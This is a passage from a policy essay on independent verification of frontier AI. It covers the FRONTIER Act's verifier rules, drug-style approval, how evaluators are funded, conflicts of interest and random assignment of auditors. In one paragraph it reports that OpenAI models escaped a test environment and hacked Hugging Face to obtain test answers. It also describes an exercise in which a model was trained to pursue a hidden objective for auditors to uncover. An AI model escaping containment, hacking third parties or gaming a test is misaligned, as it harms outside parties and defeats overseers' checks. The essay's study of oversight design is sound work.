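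Under the bill, the IVO would have to send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer therefore could not ask for a softer draft before officials saw the original, but the bill doesn't stop the developer and the IVO from discussing the findings while the IVO is still working. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

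The IVO must report within seven days if new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This would be a back-check if a different IVO did it, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO or require any of these checks to be random.

### What would happen after a bad finding

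A developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done, or planned to do, about the recommended changes. The IVO's opinion on whether this was enough would then go to the Under Secretary. A company that refused access or failed to respond could be fined up to $1 million a day. That maximum is about a fifth of average daily revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies.

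The bill leaves it to the Under Secretary to write rules on when a developer must make the recommended changes. Until those rules take effect, a developer could apparently reject the advice, report this honestly and release the model, unless the danger was imminent.

If an IVO decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgement, and then for 90 days at a time based on a written finding. An order could apply only to particular users or uses, just as California barred Waymo's driverless cars only from freeways. The company could ask for a hearing and later go to court. Breaking an order could cost it $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could be imprisoned for up to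 ten years.

The bill would make this the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Developers would know which procedure to expect, but officials would have no alternative if it proved too slow.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to have adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which most auditors paid by their clients lack. It may also tempt them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, and developers might then miss the important ones.

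The threat also depends on someone finding the failure. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could work for years without one, and the Under Secretary would need to order repeat assessments even when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

An IVO's main risk would be losing its licence, because the bill protects it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, whereas women with PIP breast implants were able to sue TÜV for negligence. A small verifier could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer, so the protection has a practical purpose, but it also removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

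### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as the kind the clause targets, although the word "new" might support an argument that existing laws would remain in force.

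The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but the federal duties would start later. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules for IVOs would be due at the end of June. Even if the government licensed the first IVO that day, the largest developers would have until mid-2028 to hire one, and the IVO's first report might not arrive until the end of that year. Illinois's audit requirement could end long before then. AVERI wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

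Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had also signed a letter opposing the June draft, which would have frozen state AI laws for three years. It also reports that, according to a summary Trahan published on 19 November, more protective state laws would remain in force. That would be a large concession, because the introduced bill allows exceptions mainly for other subjects, such as protecting children.

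The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, and the House sent it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). In August, one of those sponsors pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal at the end of November. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

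Senators have been negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their September draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | Who receives the report? | What follows a bad finding? |
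|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary way to meet a binding law) | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer, which promises adequate access | Developer and AI Office | Developer must reduce the risk to a level it can justify, and the Commission can fine it or restrict the model |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, whose board reviews compliance | No penalty |
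| Federal reviews before release (voluntary) | Government | Taxpayers | Developer, which can decline | Government | Developer decides what to do |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (bill) | Developer | Developer, but not by result | Developer must open its records but can forbid copying | Developer, then officials and a redacted copy for the public | Fines if the developer broke its own framework |
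| FRONTIER Act IVO (bill) | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer must give access to unredacted material | Government and developer together, then a redacted copy for the public | Developer must respond, and the government can suspend the model if the danger is imminent |

The table omits California and New York because their laws don't require a verifier. The FRONTIER Act differs most from the voluntary arrangements in its rules on access and reports. Unlike Gujarat's reform of pollution audits, it lets the developer choose the verifier.

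### Should AI models need approval, as drugs do?

Under every arrangement in the table, a developer can release a model without asking permission, and the model stays on the market if the government hasn't reached a decision. Drugs can't be sold until the government approves them, and some people want the same rule for frontier AI.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and makes the licence to sell depend at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI poorly. The difficulties they list include defining the product, dealing with harms of unknown probability, and dividing responsibility among the many companies that build, adapt and run a model.

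A drug remains the same molecule, but a developer may change a model several times in a few months, and customers may retrain it or connect it to new tools, so an approval could be out of date within weeks. Supporters of approval can reply that regulators already deal with changing products. The FDA lets makers of medical devices that use AI get some future changes approved in advance if they describe the changes and how they will test them. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary define which modifications to a model are "substantial" enough to need a new risk assessment. Small changes with large effects, such as a better harness, would be difficult to classify.

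Models also have no single use. The FDA weighs a cancer drug's side effects against its benefit to people with that cancer, whereas a general-purpose model may help one person write a letter and another break into a bank. Drug approval doesn't cover every use either, since doctors legally prescribe approved drugs for purposes the FDA never reviewed. A regulator of models could let customers judge usefulness and check only for a short list of severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, but it would then have no obvious way to decide how much risk is too much. If it also weighed benefits, it would need the same doubtful forecasts as an IVO under the FRONTIER Act.

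The lack of agreed endpoints is the hardest objection to answer. Nobody can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes the way a heart drug trial counts heart attacks. Ruling out a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per use would take about 30,000 trials without a disaster, each realistic enough that the model behaved as it would outside the test. Regulators would have to rely on surrogate measures, such as scores on hacking tasks, and drug regulation shows that plausible surrogates can be badly misleading.

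Supporters can answer that drug trials did not begin with agreed endpoints either. In 1962, Congress first required proof that drugs work, and companies, doctors and the FDA spent the following decades settling how to measure whether they did. A requirement to prove safety would give AI developers a strong reason to pay for better tests. Carpenter and Ezell put more weight on learning first from lighter regulation and improvements in testing. Incident reports and audits could provide some of that experience, though only if the audits are thorough enough to find problems.

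Approval before sale might also come too late, since a developer can use a model internally, or thieves can steal it, months before release. The FDA partly addresses the same problem with drugs by also reviewing a company's plans before the first human trial. An AI regulator could similarly require permission before a large training run or before internal use. But it would then have even less evidence for its decision, since nobody can test a model before it is trained.

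## Who should pay for AI verification, and how can the verifier stay independent?

Under most current laws and agreements that call for outside checks, an AI developer chooses and pays its own verifier. Some verifiers refuse developers' money but still need developers' permission to see the next model. The alternatives include a shared fund, insurers, a levy and government laboratories. A fund or a levy could copy most of what worked in Gujarat at little cost to the largest companies. But each specialty has only a few qualified groups, and many of their staff have worked for a developer or may want to.

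### How AI verifiers get their money

METR depends on donations and names foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among its donors. It also earns a little from a technical contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models.

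Testers would find it hard to do without free computing from the developer. Some hacking tests let a model process 100 million tokens per attempt. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $1,000, and the 300 attempts needed to rule out a 1% success rate would cost $300,000. Relying on free computing puts pressure on the tester, but the developer could reduce that pressure by promising the computing for a fixed period, whatever the tester finds.

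Apollo Research charges developers for evaluations. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says it generally asks for market rates. It refuses work if payment depends on the result, takes no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in them.

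In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, because it doubted that a non-profit could meet the demand. It raised money from investors and began building tools to monitor AI agents, initially for the leading companies that develop or use them. Apollo could therefore evaluate a developer and also sell it software, much as Arthur Andersen both audited Enron and sold it consulting. As a safeguard, Apollo has reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first.

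AVERI promotes outside audits but does not plan to sell them. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists its funders, which include foundations, an insurance company, and several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides most of the money, and five developers have offered free use of their models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, told Kahn that the donors from AI companies wanted more accountability. METR would refuse money from donors who still work at those companies.

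The research non-profit FAR.AI allows some income from for-profit AI developers, but its *We are committed to transparency* caps that income at 10% of FAR.AI's revenue. A group can afford to lose a client that provides 2% of its income.

Governments pay for the largest testing teams. Brundage and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million in annual funding and over 100 technical staff, and that its American counterpart, CAISI, has far less. They estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI.

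### Ties other than fees

A verifier that takes no fee can still fear losing access. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four developers, METR for example let each company withdraw without any announcement until the company had approved the use of its private information. METR also set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships, and stands by its conclusions.

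The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. That seems too strong, since METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. But outsiders could not easily tell METR from a verifier that criticises minor faults and avoids the findings most likely to end its access.

Assessors may also be tied to AI companies through jobs and shares. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors who used to work for AI companies may still hold shares they can't yet sell, and that others may hope for a job at a company they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR and AVERI, has published a standard, AEF-1, that covers some of these conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence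 in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its checklist covers only staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, would not have to report that. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

According to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's own disclosures, one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. Readers could learn of the conflict from those disclosures, but not from the checklist answer alone. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require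 Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds.

Personal relationships are harder to regulate. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that former employees of the leading companies are well suited to evaluating those companies' models.

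They have a point, because a strict rule on past employment would exclude many of the people who know how developers train models. A rule on future employment would address the incentive more directly. A former employee who has sold her shares gains nothing from a lenient report, but one who hopes to return may gain a great deal. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. But a verifier will find it harder to recruit staff if it forbids them to join a developer for a year after they leave. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says METR already competes with developers for staff, which raises its costs.

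Donors can have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators. This is a weaker tie than a fee, since a foundation's grant rarely depends on what one report concludes, and some donors give because they fear the technology. A useful test, from METR's own policy on conflicts, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. An evaluator can publish its donors' stakes and let readers decide.

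A contract can also keep a verifier from publishing what it finds. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restrict its right to publish non-confidential findings, and it won't give up its freedom to discuss models already on the market. But the confidentiality agreements it has signed often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

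In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not acknowledge OpenAI's support in its paper until then. OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Its contract with Epoch prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until about the time of o3's launch, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

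Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake and should have insisted on being open with its contributors as a condition of its deal with OpenAI. He also said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch's test and OpenAI's used different versions of the model and partly different problems, and OpenAI's probably used more computing power, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers. But outsiders couldn't check the verbal promise, and before 20 December they didn't know there was anything to check. Epoch could have taken the same fee with much less damage if it had named the sponsor on the first day and kept some of the answers to itself.

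Epoch still works for AI companies, including OpenAI, which engaged it in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data. On its *Funders* page, Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. Most of its money comes from donors. The largest, the foundation Coefficient Giving, gave $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, a financial tie that a rule about fees would not cover.

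### Developer pays, with rules on conflicts

The simplest proposal is to keep the present arrangement and regulate it, as the FRONTIER Act would by licensing verifiers and restricting their financial links with developers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill because it would create a market for verification. They think the talent already exists in groups such as METR, Apollo and SecureBio, in cybersecurity companies and in large audit firms, and that steady demand would attract more of it from developers. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted licensed private verifiers for two years.

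AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verifiers would have a financial reason to go easy on the developers that choose and pay them. The risk of losing a government licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but only if somebody would notice their leniency. Evidence from bond ratings and car inspections supports the objection, though the verifiers in those cases could not lose their licences over a catastrophe.

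Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how freely developers should choose their evaluators and how much power the government should have. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a framework Anthropic published in June 2026 calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient evaluator. The framework would let the government block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. OpenAI's blueprint would have each developer hire its own auditor and would give the government only an advisory role. CAISI would set the audit method but not the level of safety a model must reach.

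Fathom calls OpenAI's separation of developer and tester the weakest of the proposals it compares, because it lacks government-licensed auditors bound by rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. It also objects that a standard for methods doesn't define what is safe enough. Both criticisms are sound, but the first applies in part to Fathom's own model, in which developers choose among competing verifiers. Fathom accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones, but it would make checks compulsory for catastrophic risks, where a lenient verifier would do the most harm.

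Anthropic's practice so far is closer to the developer-pays model than its framework is. In October 2026, Anthropic said that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and had chosen all three itself.

### A pooled fund that chooses the assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set qualifications for assessors, rotate them after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could provide the initial funding.

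They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, they put the leading companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million, and 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million.

Spending has grown sharply since then. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion. At the same rate, Amazon would owe $100 million, Alphabet about $90 million, and Meta about $63 million, or roughly $250 million together. The actual total would be lower because some of this spending is on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

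AVERI's target budget works out at about $464,000 per employee per year, which gives a rough idea of what each sum could buy:

| Source of money | Amount per year | Staff it could support at AVERI's cost |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI's target budget | $6.5 million | 14 |
| One company's contribution, lowest 2025 figure | $9.5 million | 20 |
| One company's contribution, highest 2025 figure | $50 million | 108 |
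| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (about $88 million) | 190 |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, 2026 forecasts | About $250 million | 540 |

Contributions from three companies could therefore pay for more people than the few hundred who did this work at the start of 2026. Even a rate one-fifth as high, 0.01%, would raise $50 million. But Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so a charge on capital spending would fall mainly on the companies that own the data centres. A fairer charge would be based on what each developer spends on computing power, whether bought or rented.

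A company that dislikes the assessments can stop contributing to a voluntary fund. Developers might also gain influence over the fund's board, and a board that disliked an assessor's criticism could cut off that assessor's income from the whole industry. The independent administrator is meant to prevent this, but a law that fixed the contributions would protect the fund better. Separate donations would give a critical assessor another source of income. The fund would also need a legal right of access for its assessors, because developers could otherwise refuse to show them anything.

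### Liability insurers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI also published, instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would assess the risk before setting a price, and would lose its own money if it was too lenient. The institute makes a second argument by comparing AI with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from fire safety than any one owner does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

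But insurers worry only about the losses they have to cover. Suppose a disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, of which the insurer's policy would cover at most $1 billion. If a thorough assessment costing $5 million a year halved that chance, it would save the public an average of $50 million a year but the insurer only $500,000, so an insurer that cared only about profit wouldn't pay for it. Insurers have a much stronger incentive to prevent frequent, moderate harms that fall within the policy's limit.

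Insurers also lack the records they use to price other risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply this data, and a government backstop for catastrophic losses too large for private insurers. The model for the backstop is the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share larger losses up to a limit. A backstop might persuade insurers to return, but it would also give them less reason to check for the risk of the worst disasters.

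CSIS, like Freedman and Hadfield, expects licensed verifiers to make AI insurable, whereas *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* expects insurance to produce good verification. Both could happen gradually, but if a government required insurance now, insurers would have to judge risks they can't yet measure.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making each developer partly liable for catastrophes its rivals cause. The companies might then insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and watch each other closely. They would understand the technology better than any ordinary insurer. But they would have to open their records to competitors, and after a problem occurred, they would all gain from hiding it.

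### Public levies and government laboratories

A public body could collect a compulsory charge and hire the verifiers. The American board that inspects company auditors gets most of its money from a similar charge, and the FDA's fees work partly this way. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. They consider payment by insurers or regulators especially promising, but they don't recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence.

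Companies could not leave a levy as they could a pooled fund, but a levy needs legislation, and the companies would lobby over the rate. The FDA's experience suggests that the industry may also accept higher fees in return for faster reviews. Setting the levy by a fixed formula, with no review deadlines attached, would reduce that risk. Lawmakers would also need to exempt small developers, or the levy would protect the largest companies from competition.

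Alternatively, the state can do the testing itself. It has access to classified information and does not need to win clients. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit a large technical team, but developers can usually pay more. A government laboratory is also vulnerable to political pressure and budget cuts, and Curi reports that the White House has preferred to let the industry police itself.

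### How the proposals compare with Gujarat

None of these plans, as written, includes all four of the features that changed in Gujarat:

| Proposal | Who assigns the verifier? | Fixed fee? | Back-checks? | Reward for accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays, under the FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a licensed list | No, the two sides negotiate it | Officials may order a repeat | Verifier can lose its licence |
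| Pooled fund | Fund, which could draw at random | Fund could set one | Not specified | Not specified |
| Liability insurance | Insurer | Insurer decides | Insurer could pay for them | Insurer's own losses, up to the policy limit |
| Public levy | Public body, which could draw at random | Public body could set one | Public body could require them | Public body could pay a bonus |
| Government laboratory | Government | Staff earn salaries | Only if another body repeats the tests | None built in |

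The missing features would be easiest to add to the fund and the levy, because one organisation would both assign the verifiers and pay them. A fixed fee should still rise with the size of the job. If reviewing one small model paid the same as reviewing a whole company, the verifier would have to skimp on the larger review, much as Gujarat's auditors did when the old fees didn't cover the cost of their measurements.

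### Random assignment with few verifiers

The Gujarat experiment could draw on more than 30 audit firms. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and some, like AVERI, don't sell audits. Suppose five groups could review a developer's whole safety case, but two have disqualifying ties to the developer. Choosing at random among the other three would still help. If one of the three is lenient, a developer that can choose will pick it every time, but a random draw will select it only a third of the time. If two groups are drawn to work separately, at least one will be strict.

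Staffing may be less of an obstacle than it seems. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Repeating that twice a year at the six companies that signed the White House accord would take about 330 person-weeks, a year's work for seven or eight people. Covering four kinds of risk in equal depth would take about 30 people. That is feasible for a field of a few hundred people, though many of them do research rather than audits.

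Specialist skills are scarcer. If only two groups can judge a model's danger in biology, and one of them has just advised the developer, only one is left and random selection is impossible. A fund could select individuals instead of organisations. Brundage told Kahn that audits could use mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, safety non-profits and universities. The fund could keep a register of such people, exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, and draw a team at random from the rest. Alternatively, an experienced group could stay with a developer for two or three years, since it takes time to learn how a company works, and the fund could randomly select only the people who repeat part of the group's tests.

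### Who would check the verifiers?

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects financial auditors. The non-profit could withdraw a verifier's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage thinks such a body could pay its staff more than the government does and still answer to the public. Until one exists, AVERI plans to do some of this work through public pressure alone. AVERI is an awkward candidate for the permanent job because its staff helped write the AEF-1 standard and it belongs to the same forum as many of the groups it would judge. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one.

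An inspector of verifiers could repeat a random sample of their tests on the same version of the model. Their judgement about a safety case would be harder to grade, since nobody knows the true risk, but the inspector could give them a model with a known fault. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. A public body could run such exercises regularly and pay a bonus to the most accurate verifiers, as in the Gujarat experiment. Verifiers might get better at finding planted faults than natural ones, so the body would have to keep changing the exercise.

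The inspector also needs penalties it can use without causing a shortage of verifiers. If only three groups can do a certain kind of review, withdrawing one group's accreditation leaves the other two with more work than they can manage, and the inspector may overlook poor work to avoid that. It could instead make the verifier return its fee, have another team redo the review, or bar the person responsible while the rest of the group keeps working.
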